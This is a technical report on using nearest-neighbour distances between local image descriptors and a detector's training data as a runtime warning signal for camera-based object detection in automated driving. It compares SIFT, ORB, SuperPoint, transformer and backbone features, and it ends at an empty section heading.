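# Nearest-neighbour distance to training data as a warning signal for camera-based detectors in automated driving

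## Why a car would check camera images against its detector's training data

Automated vehicles find other road users partly by camera, using an object detector, a neural network that marks the objects in camera images. The detector learned to do this from a training set, a large collection of images in which people had boxed and labelled the objects. A good detector makes few mistakes on images that resemble its training set, but tends to make more on other images, often without any outward sign. One proposed warning signal is nearest-neighbour distance to training data. Software on the vehicle measures how far the current image is from the most similar material in the training set, and treats a large distance as a reason to trust the detector less.

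A car's detector can encounter conditions and objects that were missing from its training data. If all its training images show towns on clear days, it may fail to recognise pedestrians in fog, where their outlines are faint and their colours washed out. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, worked through the safety case of a stop-sign detector for the British standards body BSI and identified fog as particularly hard for it. The chosen model met its accuracy target up to a simulated haze level of 0.5. The training set may also have no label for an object on the road. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dog. Cityscapes, a standard set of labelled street scenes, has no class for dogs, so a network trained on it cannot label one correctly. New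 kinds of objects also appear on roads after the training data has been labelled. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point to electric scooters, whose riders a detector would generally classify as pedestrians.

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a rectangular bounding box, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Engineers set a confidence threshold and discard the boxes below it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.695 for a detector they trained to find runways from a landing aircraft. Confidence sometimes drops in fog or in front of a dog, but not always. The detector computes the score from the same learned features as the box and the class, and training tuned the score only on training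 images, so its value on other images is an extrapolation. In *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) describe the typical result as a confident wrong answer. The detector may also miss the dog altogether, in which case there is no box and so no confidence score to check.

In the laboratory, engineers find such errors by comparing the detector's output with labels. A car on the road has no labels for its camera images, so it must rely on proxy signals that its software can compute as the detector runs. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends using labels that arrive later to measure true performance offline.

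A car would compare camera images with its detector's training data mostly because there is no complete written list of acceptable conditions to check against. Abrecht and colleagues note that a description of a traffic scene can be as detailed as weather, lighting, colour and texture, but the combinations at pixel level are practically infinite and can't all be specified. According to *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), engineers state and verify their assumptions in an ordinary system, but many of a learned system's assumptions are implicit in its training data, so the way to check them in operation is to compare incoming data with that training data.

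### Fog, dogs and the operational design domain

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training set. The foggy street and the dog are both OOD, for different reasons. Fog, night or a different camera causes a covariate shift, in which the scene looks different but contains the same types of object. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines covariate shift formally as a change in the distribution of images, *p(x)*, while *p(y|x)*, the relation between an image *x* and its correct label *y*, stays the same. The dog is a semantic shift, a change in what the scene contains, and the detector's list of labels has no entry for it.

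This matters for what the car can do next. In fog a right answer exists, and a backup sensor or some image clean-up may recover it. For an object outside the known classes, Ferreira and colleagues advise against any reaction that depends on getting a better estimate. (Their vocabulary differs. They call a new class "novelty" and keep "semantic shift" for known classes in unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats in front of a detector trained in summer. The wider sense, which includes new classes, is the one used here.)

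Both kinds of shift are easy to confuse with leaving the operational design domain, partly because its abbreviation, ODD, looks like OOD, for "out of distribution". The car industry usually uses the definition from the engineering society SAE, which covers the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, including environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road features. This domain is described in writing, and the safety guarantees hold only inside it. The training distribution has no such description and depends on what the collected images contain. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with traffic signs. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside it, but the model may never have learned that sign.

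Training data can also fall outside the conditions a system is designed for. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic training images against their definition of a normal landing approach, only 7,868 (about 64%) fell inside it. They later added fog, blur and noise to their test images but left the aircraft's recorded position and attitude unchanged. Their design-domain monitor read only position and attitude, so it could not detect the changes. Similarly, a car that checks only its map position and the time of day would not detect a misted windscreen.

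### What a monitor can inspect

A runtime monitor runs alongside the detector and warns when the detector's output may be unreliable. Schotschneider and colleagues classify these monitors by whether they inspect the detector's inputs, internal activations or outputs.

An input monitor works on the image alone. Dario and colleagues measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges in every training image, fitted a distribution to each property, and flagged any new image with a value in the extreme tails. *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts* (2024) is closer to this report's subject because its method compares the camera frame directly with a training image, though one picked at random rather than the most similar one. The method compares the two images' colour histograms and returns control to a human when the Bhattacharyya distance between them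 (a measure of how little they overlap) exceeds 0.30.

Internal activations are the numbers that the detector's layers compute on the way to an answer. One common design records the range of each activation over the training set and raises an alarm when a new image produces a value outside that range. Output monitors check the detector's confidence, the spread of its answers over several randomised passes through the network, or disagreement between two models. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle fitted with camera and lidar models for this last kind of check.

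Schotschneider and colleagues judge that input monitors catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. They rate internal monitoring highest for OOD errors, though it needs more computation, and find output monitoring simple but vulnerable to the overconfidence described above. Their assessment counts slightly against any method that works from the image alone. However, it is based on published work rather than a common test, and that work leans towards image classification, where the network gives one label per image. Their overview lists object detection as a task for six of its sixteen monitors.

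Before the car goes on the road, engineers run an algorithm over the detector's training images. The algorithm selects keypoints, such as corners and blobs, and turns the small region around each into a local descriptor, a vector that summarises the region's appearance. The engineers store these vectors as the reference set. While the car drives, the same algorithm computes descriptors for each new camera image, and a search finds the closest reference descriptor to each one. The distance between the two is the nearest-neighbour distance. A formula, perhaps just an average, combines these distances into a disparity score for the image or for a region of it. A higher score means that the image or region is less like the training set. If the score passes a threshold that the engineers chose beforehand, the monitor issues a warning.

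The classification of nearest-neighbour distance depends on where the descriptors come from. If a fixed algorithm computes them from the pixels, the score is an input monitor and does not depend on the detector. Many published studies instead take the descriptors from inside a neural network, often the one they are monitoring, which makes the method a monitor of internal activations. Dario and colleagues separate the two because an alarm raised on internal features may mean that the image is unfamiliar or that the model has made an error on a familiar one, and the alarm alone does not show which. They therefore class nearest-neighbour search on internal features as a monitor of model errors and reserve the name OOD monitor for methods that use only the input data or its metadata.

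Hodge and colleagues instead distinguish "filters" built into the model from "wrappers" placed around it. Among methods that need no labels, the wrappers are those that measure distance from a new input to the training data. They say such methods have few settings to tune and are explainable, which helps in a safety case. They also warn that these methods are sensitive to noise and often scale badly to large or high-dimensional data. A reference set drawn from a whole training set is both large and high-dimensional.

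### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A study can test whether a disparity score identifies images from unfamiliar conditions, or whether it identifies images on which the detector made a mistake. Success on one test does not imply success on the other, since a detector may cope well with light fog and still miss a pedestrian on a clear day in an ordinary street. Dario and colleagues, following earlier work by Guérin, call OOD detection at best a rough proxy for model error. Even an error can be harmless. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network that mistakes an unknown road sign for a different sign that also requires the driver to stop. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of how developers test driving systems, makes a similar point about monitoring in general, that a shift in the data need not change the safety verdict.

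The usual measures apply to either test. To illustrate them, suppose a monitor scores 20 foggy frames and 20 clear ones. From highest score to lowest, the frames are 12 foggy, then 2 clear, 7 foggy, 8 clear, 1 foggy and 10 clear.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. The foggy frame scores higher in 376 of the 400 possible pairs of one foggy and one clear frame, so AUROC is 0.94, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

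Average precision (AP) is the mean of the precision values at the twenty foggy frames. The precision at each one is the share of frames that are foggy, counting from the top of the list down to and including that frame. AP is also 0.94 here, but only because the two groups are the same size. With ten copies of every clear frame, a more realistic mixture for a car that seldom meets fog, AP would fall to 0.76 and AUROC would stay the same. Researchers also use AP to score detectors. They rank predicted boxes by confidence and count a box as correct if it overlaps a labelled object of the same class closely enough.

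FPR95, short for the false-positive rate at 95%, needs the most care, because papers use the name in two opposite senses. Some authors set the threshold so that the monitor catches 95% of the unfamiliar inputs and report the share of familiar ones that trigger a false alarm. Others set it so that the monitor accepts 95% of the familiar inputs and report the share of unfamiliar ones that slip through. Lower is better in both cases, but the numbers are not interchangeable:

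| Measure | 20 foggy, 20 clear | 20 foggy, 200 clear |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| AP, foggy frames as the target | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| FPR95, catching 95% of foggy frames: clear frames flagged | 10% | 10% |
| FPR95, accepting 95% of clear frames: foggy frames missed | 40% | 40% |

The same monitor on the same frames has an FPR95 of 10% or 40%, depending on the paper's convention. Both figures are far higher than a driver would tolerate. A monitor that accepts 95% of familiar frames flags the other 5%, which at ten frames a second averages one false alarm every two seconds unless the signal is smoothed over time.

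To test whether a monitor catches detector errors, researchers label images by whether the detector was right or wrong instead of whether they are foggy or clear. Dario and colleagues do this with three measures. They count an image as dangerous if the detector misses an object in it or reports one that is not there, and then report how many dangerous images the monitor stops (safety gain), how many it lets through (residual hazard) and how many harmless ones it rejects (availability cost). Hodge and colleagues want developers to write requirements from the start as a false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate, because "a robust OOD detector" does not specify anything to measure. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* adds detection delay, which none of these measures captures.

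### What the standards ask for once the car is on the road

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually cited as ISO 21448 after the international standards body that published it, deals with hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken but its specification or performance falls short, as when a detector fails in fog. The standard also covers activities during operation, for which it lists topics to observe and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. Abrecht and colleagues read this clause as requiring field monitoring, to check that the earlier estimate of remaining risk was correct and to find new risks as the world changes.

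ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), tailors and extends this for AI components. Its chapter on operation covers technical safety measures, field data collection, periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument, and retraining followed by renewed validation and approval. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the duty as continuous monitoring, mechanisms for responding to unacceptable risks, and renewed approval before a modified AI system returns to operation. ISO lists both of its documents for revision.

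Much of this describes a slow loop, in which a manufacturer learns from its fleet over months. A disparity score could feed that loop by picking out unfamiliar images for engineers to look at. It could also serve as a technical safety measure that acts within a fraction of a second, but the manufacturer would then need a number for the alarm threshold. ISO/PAS 8800 is unlikely to supply one. Its scope statement excludes the details of specific AI methods. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), it also assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but this has not been done for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a human to take over. The document also applies to AI used as a safety mechanism, so a monitor built on learned features would need its own safety argument.

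## How an image becomes a set of local descriptors

The best-known local descriptors come from image matching, in which software finds the same physical point in two photographs, for example to work out how a camera moved between them. *From handcrafted to deep local features* (Csurka, Dance and Humenberger, 2018) lists what such a descriptor should withstand, including a new viewpoint, different lighting, image noise, compression artefacts and blur. But darkness and blur can harm the detector, so a runtime monitor needs descriptors that change enough under these conditions for it to measure the difference. It therefore matters which changes each descriptor cancels, and at which step.

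### SIFT

The scale-invariant feature transform, or SIFT, is the standard example. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, gives the full recipe. The algorithm first blurs a greyscale image with Gaussian filters of increasing width *σ*. Calling the blurred image *L*, it subtracts neighbouring versions from each other:

*D(x, y, σ) = L(x, y, kσ) − L(x, y, σ)*

With three blur levels for each doubling of *σ*, *k* is about 1.26. *D* has a peak or a trough wherever the image contains a blob of roughly the size *σ*. The algorithm compares every value of *D* with its 26 neighbours, eight at the same blur level and nine each at the levels above and below, and keeps it only if it is larger than all of them or smaller than all of them. The values it keeps, called scale-space extrema, are the candidate keypoints. Each has a size as well as a position, so a wheel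 can produce the same keypoint when it is near and when it is far away.

The next step, keypoint localisation, fits a quadratic curve around each candidate to find its exact position, then removes unstable candidates. It drops a candidate if the absolute value of *D* is below 0.03, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, because a little noise could shift such a faint point. It also drops candidates on straight edges, where the position along the edge is arbitrary. In Lowe's small example image, 729 of 832 candidates remain after the contrast test and 536 after the edge test. A 500 by 500 pixel image typically gives about 2,000 keypoints.

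The algorithm finds a keypoint's dominant orientation by collecting the brightness gradients around it in a histogram with 36 directions. The highest peak sets the orientation. Any other peak at least 80% as high creates another keypoint at the same place, which happens for about 15% of points.

The descriptor is a set of smaller histograms. The algorithm lays a grid of 16 by 16 samples over the region, rotated to match the orientation, and divides it into 4 by 4 cells. In each cell it adds up the gradient strengths in each of 8 directions, which makes 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. A gradient can move by up to four samples and still count towards the same cell, so small distortions change the descriptor only a little.

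Finally, the algorithm scales the 128 numbers to a vector of length 1, caps each number at 0.2 and rescales the vector to length 1. The cap limits the influence of a few very strong gradients, such as those around a highlight. Software compares two vectors by Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between them. Because no entry is negative, this distance ranges from 0 to about 1.41.

Normalisation can make a monitor miss a loss of contrast that affects the detector. Suppose every pixel value *I* changes to *aI + b*. The constant *b* drops out because gradients are differences between pixels, and the factor *a* drops out when the vector is scaled to length 1. The usual optical model of fog has this form, since light from an object weakens by a factor that depends on distance and the fog adds a constant grey. A pedestrian's coat may lose half its contrast in fog and keep nearly the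 same 128 numbers, with somewhat more noise in them, while the detector has to work from the faded pixels.

Fog does affect the contrast test, because that test comes before normalisation. If the contrast halves, a keypoint with a *D* value of 0.05 drops to 0.025 and is rejected, while one with 0.08 drops to 0.04 and is kept, with its descriptor almost unchanged. A disparity score that averages the distances of the remaining keypoints might hardly change.

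### ORB

*ORB* (Rublee, Rabaud and colleagues, 2011) offered a much faster alternative. Its name stands for "oriented FAST and rotated BRIEF", after the two older methods it combines.

FAST finds the corners by comparing each pixel with a circle of pixels around it. It accepts the pixel as a corner if an unbroken arc of the circle is all brighter or all darker than the centre by more than a threshold *t*. ORB ranks the corners by their Harris score, which measures how strongly the brightness varies in two directions. It repeats the search on several shrunken copies of the image to find corners of different sizes.

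For the orientation, ORB computes the brightness-weighted centre of the patch and takes the direction from the keypoint to that centre. (Samoilenko (2025), in *Mathematical Analysis of Image Matching Techniques*, describes a histogram of gradients here, as in SIFT, but two other comparisons of the algorithms, discussed below, both give the weighted centre.)

ORB's descriptor builds on BRIEF (Calonder, Lepetit and colleagues, 2010), which compares the brightness of pairs of points instead of computing gradients. ORB uses 256 pairs, rotated to match the keypoint's orientation. Each pair contributes one bit, 1 if the first point is darker than the second and 0 otherwise, so the descriptor is a string of 256 bits, or 32 bytes. BRIEF draws its pairs at random, whereas ORB uses pairs selected by machine learning so that their bits vary widely and correlate little with one another. Software compares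 two strings by Hamming distance, the number of differing bits. For example, 10110010 and 10011010 differ in the third and fifth places, so their distance is 2.

ORB's descriptor is invariant to more lighting changes than SIFT's. Each bit records only which of two points is darker, so the string is unaffected by any change that preserves the order of brightness, including the non-linear tone curves that cameras apply. But FAST's threshold *t* is a fixed difference in brightness, so ORB also loses faint keypoints as contrast falls.

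Both algorithms discard colour, which *Vision-Based Environmental Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2022) lists among SIFT's disadvantages. They also discard rotation, because they turn each patch to its dominant orientation before describing it. An overturned truck, one of the unfamiliar objects that Ferreira and colleagues want a monitor to catch, therefore yields many of the same descriptors as an upright one.

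### Fog and darkness in the keypoint count

Engineers who use these algorithms on vehicles report losing keypoints in bad conditions. *Stereo Visual Odometry with Deep Learning-Based Point and Line Feature Matching* (Kannapiran, Bendapudi and colleagues, 2023), which estimates a car's motion from its cameras, reports that ORB and SIFT cannot find enough points in fog and perform poorly at night. Blur has a similar effect on SIFT, according to *Vision-Based Environmental Perception for Autonomous Driving*. *Benchmarking Visual Feature Representations for LiDAR-Inertial-Visual Odometry Under Challenging Conditions* (2026) describes a substantial drop in keypoints in low light and mentions a common remedy, lowering the detection threshold. This helps with matching, but in a monitor it would remove part of the evidence that the image is dark.

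*An Illumination-Robust Feature Extractor Augmented by Relightable 3D Reconstruction* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measured how many keypoints are lost when the lighting changes and how much the remaining descriptors change. It used sets of photographs taken from a fixed position under different lighting, with the keypoints in the brightest photograph of each set as the reference. SIFT found only 29% of these keypoints again in the other photographs. The descriptors of those it found had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the reference descriptors, where 1 means the same direction. For SIFT descriptors scaled to length 1, that corresponds to a Euclidean distance of about 0.42, out of a maximum of 1.41.

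A monitor built on SIFT or ORB should therefore record the number of keypoints as well as the distances. But the count is hard to interpret, because an empty motorway under a clear sky also has few corners. An object with a large plain surface, such as the side of a white trailer, may have hardly any keypoints, and a monitor that works only at keypoints cannot flag a region without them. Keypoints that appear and disappear between frames also make the score jump, which a later section discusses.

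### SIFT and ORB under test

Heinly, Dunn and Frahm (2012) ran the most useful comparison, in *Comparative Evaluation of Binary Features*. For each set of photographs of the same scene, they matched the first photograph to all the others. The software proposed a match only if the closest descriptor was clearly closer than the second closest, and the match counted as correct if it lay within 2.5 pixels of the true position. In the results below, each algorithm uses its own keypoints. The matching score is the share of all keypoints that were matched correctly. Recall is the same share, counting only keypoints that had a true counterpart in the other photograph.

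| Change between photographs | Matching score, SIFT | Matching score, ORB | Recall, SIFT | Recall, ORB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 29% | 34% | 74% | 53% |
| Day to night | 6% | 4% | 40% | 13% |
| Blur | 7% | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Rotation | 55% | 53% | 79% | 62% |

Dividing the matching score by recall gives a rough estimate of the share of keypoints that had a counterpart. For SIFT, this is about 39% after a change of exposure and 15% between day and night. Night therefore removes keypoints, and it also alters the descriptors of those that remain, since recall falls from 74% to 40%. A longer exposure brightens the whole picture roughly evenly, and both algorithms cancel that kind of change. At night, street lamps and headlights light surfaces from new directions and move the shadows, which no normalisation can undo. Descriptors give a monitor a better chance of detecting night than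 of detecting thin, even fog.

These tests measure matching, but a monitor uses the same distances differently. A match can fail because several stored descriptors are about equally close, as with the windows of an office block. The nearest descriptor is still close, so the monitor would correctly treat the patch as familiar.

*Image Matching Using SIFT, SURF, BRIEF and ORB* (Karami, Prasad and Shehata, 2017) compares a picture with artificially altered versions of it and reports matches as a share of the average number of keypoints in the two images. With changed brightness and colour, SIFT matched 76.7% and ORB 63.6%. After a 45-degree rotation, SIFT matched 65.4% and ORB 46.2%, but at 180 degrees ORB reached 100% and SIFT 92%. With random black and white specks at a level of 30%, the two were about equal, at 53.8% for SIFT and 54.5% for ORB. The original picture has the same 248 SIFT keypoints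 and 261 ORB keypoints in every test, which suggests that the results all come from a single picture, so the smaller differences mean little.

In the noise test, the specks raised ORB's keypoint count from 261 to 308, so a poor image does not always have fewer keypoints. Some of the extra keypoints are probably false corners. DeTone, Malisiewicz and Rabinovich (2017), in *SuperPoint*, found FAST very prone to detecting false corners on 1,000 computer drawings of simple shapes, where the true corners are known. Adding noise reduced its average precision from 0.405 to 0.061. SIFT blurs the image before it looks for keypoints, which reduces the effect of noise. Lowe reports that SIFT's orientations stayed accurate 95% of the time with noise of up to 10% of the brightness range, and that most of the remaining errors came from finding the keypoint's location and size.

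SIFT and ORB differ much more in speed than in robustness. On a desktop processor, Heinly and colleagues needed 572 milliseconds per image to find SIFT keypoints and 17 to find ORB keypoints, plus 314 microseconds to compute each SIFT descriptor and 4.8 for each ORB descriptor. An image with 1,000 keypoints would therefore take about 886 milliseconds with SIFT and 22 with ORB. A graphics processor cut the SIFT total to about 44 milliseconds. Karami and colleagues measured a smaller gap, with SIFT taking 0.13 seconds and ORB 0.03 in the brightness test. *Monocular Camera Localization for Automated Vehicles Using Image Retrieval* (Joa and Borrelli, 2021) describes a system that locates a car from its camera. Joa and Borrelli wanted the whole cycle to take less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop without a graphics processor, so they chose ORB and accepted the loss of accuracy.

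ORB also saves memory. A reference set with 1,000 descriptors from each of 10,000 training images takes 320 megabytes with ORB and 1.28 gigabytes with SIFT, even if each SIFT number is stored in one byte. Keeping fewer keypoints per image would shrink both sets. On overlapping satellite images, Samoilenko found that going from 100 to 2,000 SIFT keypoints per image raised the share of geometrically consistent matches only from 32.2% to 36.1%. That result may not carry over to monitoring, because a hundred keypoints can be enough to align two images and still leave none on a dog at the roadside.

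### Descriptors learned by neural networks

SuperPoint, a network by DeTone and colleagues, finds keypoints and describes them in one pass. It divides a greyscale image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels. For each cell, it outputs the probability that each pixel is a keypoint, the probability that the cell contains no keypoint, and a vector of 256 numbers. The software then interpolates between these vectors to get a descriptor at each keypoint, and scales each descriptor to length 1.

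The training needed no human labels. DeTone and colleagues first taught the network to find corners in their computer drawings. They then ran it on 100 warped copies of each of 80,000 photographs and combined the results into keypoint labels. Finally, they trained the network on pairs of a photograph and its warped copy, making descriptors of the same point more similar and those of different points less similar. The training images also included random noise, motion blur and brightness changes, so the network learned to suppress some of the changes that a monitor should report.

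SuperPoint works well for matching. On HPatches, a public collection of 116 scenes photographed under changing light or from changing viewpoints, its matching score was 0.47, compared with 0.31 for SIFT and 0.27 for ORB. In the lighting test by Zhao and colleagues, a SuperPoint network that they trained themselves found 40% of the reference keypoints again, compared with 29% for SIFT. Kannapiran and colleagues say that SuperPoint copes well with fog but, like the older methods, performs poorly at night. Coping well with fog has a drawback for a monitor, because the keypoint count then gives less warning. DeTone and colleagues report that SuperPoint takes about 13 milliseconds per image on a graphics card.

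A vision transformer provides descriptors without selecting keypoints. It cuts an image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide, turns each patch into a vector, and repeatedly updates every vector with information from the others. Engineers can take a model such as Meta's DINOv2, already trained on a huge general collection of images, and use its patch vectors as they are. The smallest DINOv2 model produces 384 numbers per patch. With 16-pixel patches, an image of 640 by 480 pixels yields 1,200 vectors that cover all of it, including the plain side of the trailer.

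Transformer patch vectors should reveal new types of object better than SIFT or ORB descriptors do. SIFT and ORB describe a small piece of texture, and a patch of dog fur can look much like a woolly coat or a hedge. A transformer's vector also reflects what surrounds the patch, and a general picture collection used for training contains many dogs. The model can therefore give a dog's patches distinctive vectors even if the car's detector was not trained to recognise dogs. If the reference set comes from street images without dogs, the nearest stored vector should be far away. The vectors are less certain to reveal unusual lighting or blur, because such models are often trained to give similar outputs for recoloured or blurred copies of one picture.

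### Using the detector's own features

The detector already computes vectors that can serve as local descriptors. Its first and largest part, the backbone, turns the image into a series of feature maps, which are coarse grids with a vector at each position. Later layers use these maps to work out the boxes and classes. For a 640 by 480 image, a feature map at one-sixteenth of the width and height has 1,200 positions, often with a few hundred numbers at each. The backbone's early layers respond mostly to edges and colours, and its later layers respond mostly to parts of objects.

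Using these vectors as descriptors costs almost nothing, because they are in memory whenever the detector runs. Only the search for nearest neighbours remains.

A better reason to use these features is that the detector's later layers work only from them. If a pedestrian in light fog produces the same features as a pedestrian on a clear day, the detector will output the same box and class, so no warning is needed. SIFT descriptors have no such link to the detector's behaviour. An unusual pattern of leaves may be far from every stored SIFT descriptor without affecting the detector, while a loss of contrast that hides a pedestrian may barely change the SIFT descriptors.

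But the monitor's dependence on the detector's features can also hide an error. Suppose that the backbone produces nearly the same features for a dog as for a piece of pavement, because its training never required it to distinguish them. The later layers then detect no object, and the nearest-neighbour distance is small because the reference set contains a lot of pavement. The monitor and the detector both miss the dog for the same reason. Fog thick enough to make a pedestrian's features resemble those of a grey road would have the same result. A separate descriptor also has weaknesses, but they are less likely to coincide with the detector's.

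Shared features are also more work to maintain. Retraining the detector changes its features, so engineers have to recompute the whole reference set and choose the alarm threshold again. With SIFT, ORB or a fixed pretrained network, they only need to add descriptors for the new training images, though they should still recheck the threshold.

Based on these arguments, the backbone seems a sensible first choice for covariate shifts such as fog and night, and a separately pretrained network seems safer for new objects such as dogs. The tests on unfamiliar scenes measure how accurate each kind of network feature is in practice. In the table below, the ratings for new object types are expectations based on how each descriptor works, because the matching studies did not test such objects.

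| Descriptor | Size | Distance | Sensitivity to lighting | Sensitivity to new object types | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 128 numbers | Euclidean | Very low for uniform changes, higher when light comes from a new direction | Low, as it describes only local texture | About 886 ms per 1,000 keypoints on a 2012 test computer, 44 ms with its graphics processor |
| ORB | 256 bits | Hamming | Very low if the order of brightness stays the same, higher when light comes from a new direction | Low, for the same reason as SIFT | About 22 ms per 1,000 keypoints on the same computer, without the graphics processor |
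| SuperPoint | 256 numbers | Euclidean | Reduced by training, but poor results at night | Low, as it learned to match points rather than recognise objects | About 13 ms on a 2017 graphics card |
| Patch features of a pretrained vision transformer | 384 numbers or more | Euclidean or cosine | Partly reduced by training | High if its training pictures included the object | A second network running beside the detector |
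| Detector backbone | Often a few hundred numbers per position | Euclidean or cosine | Similar to the detector's own | Uncertain, and low where the detector confuses the object with something familiar | Almost none beyond the search |

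## How the distance to the training set is computed

Whichever descriptor the engineers choose, the nearest-neighbour distance of a new descriptor *x* is the smallest distance between it and any of the *n* descriptors in the reference set *R*:

*d₁(x) = min ‖x − r‖, over all r in R*

Here ‖x − r‖ is the Euclidean distance, or the Hamming distance for ORB. For learned features, some studies, such as *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If all vectors have length 1, the choice between Euclidean and cosine distance matters little, because the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so both give the same nearest neighbour.

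The distance to a single neighbour can be misleading. Suppose one training image shows a dog that nobody labelled. Every similar dog on the road then has a close neighbour in the reference set, although the detector learned nothing about dogs from that image. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, describe the same problem with noise in training sets, where a new input looks familiar only because it is close to a noisy point.

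The usual protection is to use more neighbours. The *k*-th-neighbour distance, *dₖ(x)*, is the distance to the *k*-th closest reference descriptor. *Catalyst* (2026) instead defines the score as the mean distance to the *k* closest descriptors. If the three closest descriptors lie at 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, then *d₁* is 0.2, *d₃* is 0.8 and the mean of the three is 0.57.

In driving data, *k* neighbours may provide much less evidence than *k* independent images would, because training images often come from video. For example, ten consecutive frames of the same unlabelled dog supply ten close neighbours. Engineers could guard against this by counting at most one neighbour per recording.

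### Distance and training density

To see why a large distance points to sparse training data, draw a ball around *x* that just reaches its *k*-th neighbour. The ball contains *k* of the *n* reference descriptors, so it holds roughly a share *k/n* of the training distribution. Dividing this share by the ball's volume gives an estimate of the density at *x*:

*p(x) ≈ k / (n · V · dₖ(x)ᵐ)*

Here *m* is the number of independent directions in which descriptors vary near *x*, and *V* is the volume of an *m*-dimensional ball of radius 1. When the *k*-th neighbour is further away, the ball is larger and the density is lower. *m* is usually much smaller than the number of entries in the descriptor vector. Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues found this for a vision transformer whose vectors have 768 entries (*Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood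 Ratio*, 2024).

The distance depends on the *m*-th root of the density, so large differences in density produce much smaller differences in distance. With *m* = 20, halving the density increases the distance by only 3.5%, and reducing the density to a thousandth increases the distance by 41%. A modest increase in distance can therefore mean that there are far fewer similar training examples.

In *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?*, Wilkinghoff and Tan (2026) show that the distance depends on *m* as well as on density, and that *m* differs from place to place. Leaves can vary in more ways than clear sky, so leaf patches may lie far from their neighbours even if the training set contains many trees. The distance also varies randomly with where the training examples happened to fall, and this variation doesn't disappear as the reference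 set grows. Under their model, with *m* = 20, it makes *d₁* vary by about 6%, which is more than the effect of halving the density, and *d₅₀* by less than 1%. Their experiments use recordings of machines, but the theory holds for any vectors.

The ball argument assumes that the density is roughly constant inside the ball. This assumption is false for a dog patch far from every stored descriptor, where the distance only measures the gap between the patch and the training data. The distance is still useful for a warning, but it can't be interpreted as a probability.

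### Image-to-class distance

Boiman, Shechtman and Irani (2008), in *In Defense of Nearest-Neighbor Based Image Classification*, used nearest-neighbour distances between local descriptors to classify photographs. Their method has no training phase. For each class, such as "car" or "dog", it stores all the descriptors from the example images. It then finds the nearest neighbour in that class of every descriptor *dᵢ* in the new image, and adds up the squared distances:

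*distance(image, class C) = Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − NN_C(dᵢ)‖²*

The class with the smallest total wins. McCann and Lowe (2011), in *Local Naive Bayes Nearest Neighbor for Image Classification*, retrace how this sum follows from probability theory:

1. Assume that the descriptors in an image are independent, given the class. The log-probability of the image is then the sum of the log-probabilities of its descriptors.
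2. Estimate the probability of each descriptor by placing a small Gaussian bump on every stored descriptor of the class and averaging the bumps.
3. Keep only the bump on the nearest stored descriptor and drop the rest.
4. Take the logarithm. The logarithm of a Gaussian is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance, so the most probable class is the one with the smallest sum.

A runtime monitor can use the same sum with only one class, the whole training set. Dividing the sum by the number of descriptors gives a rough measure of how improbable the image is. McCann and Lowe also merged all the classes into one searchable index, but they did it for speed. It made classification 100 times faster on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of 256 kinds of object.

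Boiman and colleagues kept every descriptor in its original form, while most systems of the time rounded each one to the nearest of a few thousand "visual words". They showed that this rounding discards much of the information that distinguishes one class from another. In a monitor, it would also make the measured distance to the training set less accurate.

Boiman and colleagues also compared an image with a whole class rather than with single images. A new street can then count as familiar even if its windows match one training image, its bus a second and its bridge a third. This prevents many false alarms, since no two streets are the same. But the sum of the descriptor distances ignores how the parts fit together, so the wheels of an overturned truck look familiar wherever they are in the picture. Boiman and colleagues optionally included each descriptor's position in the image. This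 may suit a car better than a photo collection, because a fixed camera nearly always sees road at the bottom of the frame, so asphalt texture at windscreen height would be unusual.

The independence assumption is clearly false for images, as McCann and Lowe concede, although classifiers built on it often work well. In a monitor, a dog close to the car may have 100 overlapping descriptors and a distant dog only 10, so the near one adds ten times as much to the sum, although each is a single unfamiliar object. According to *Image-to-Class Distance Metric Learning for Image Classification*, the method also performs poorly with few descriptors, and with many the search requires a lot of computation.

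### Deep nearest neighbours

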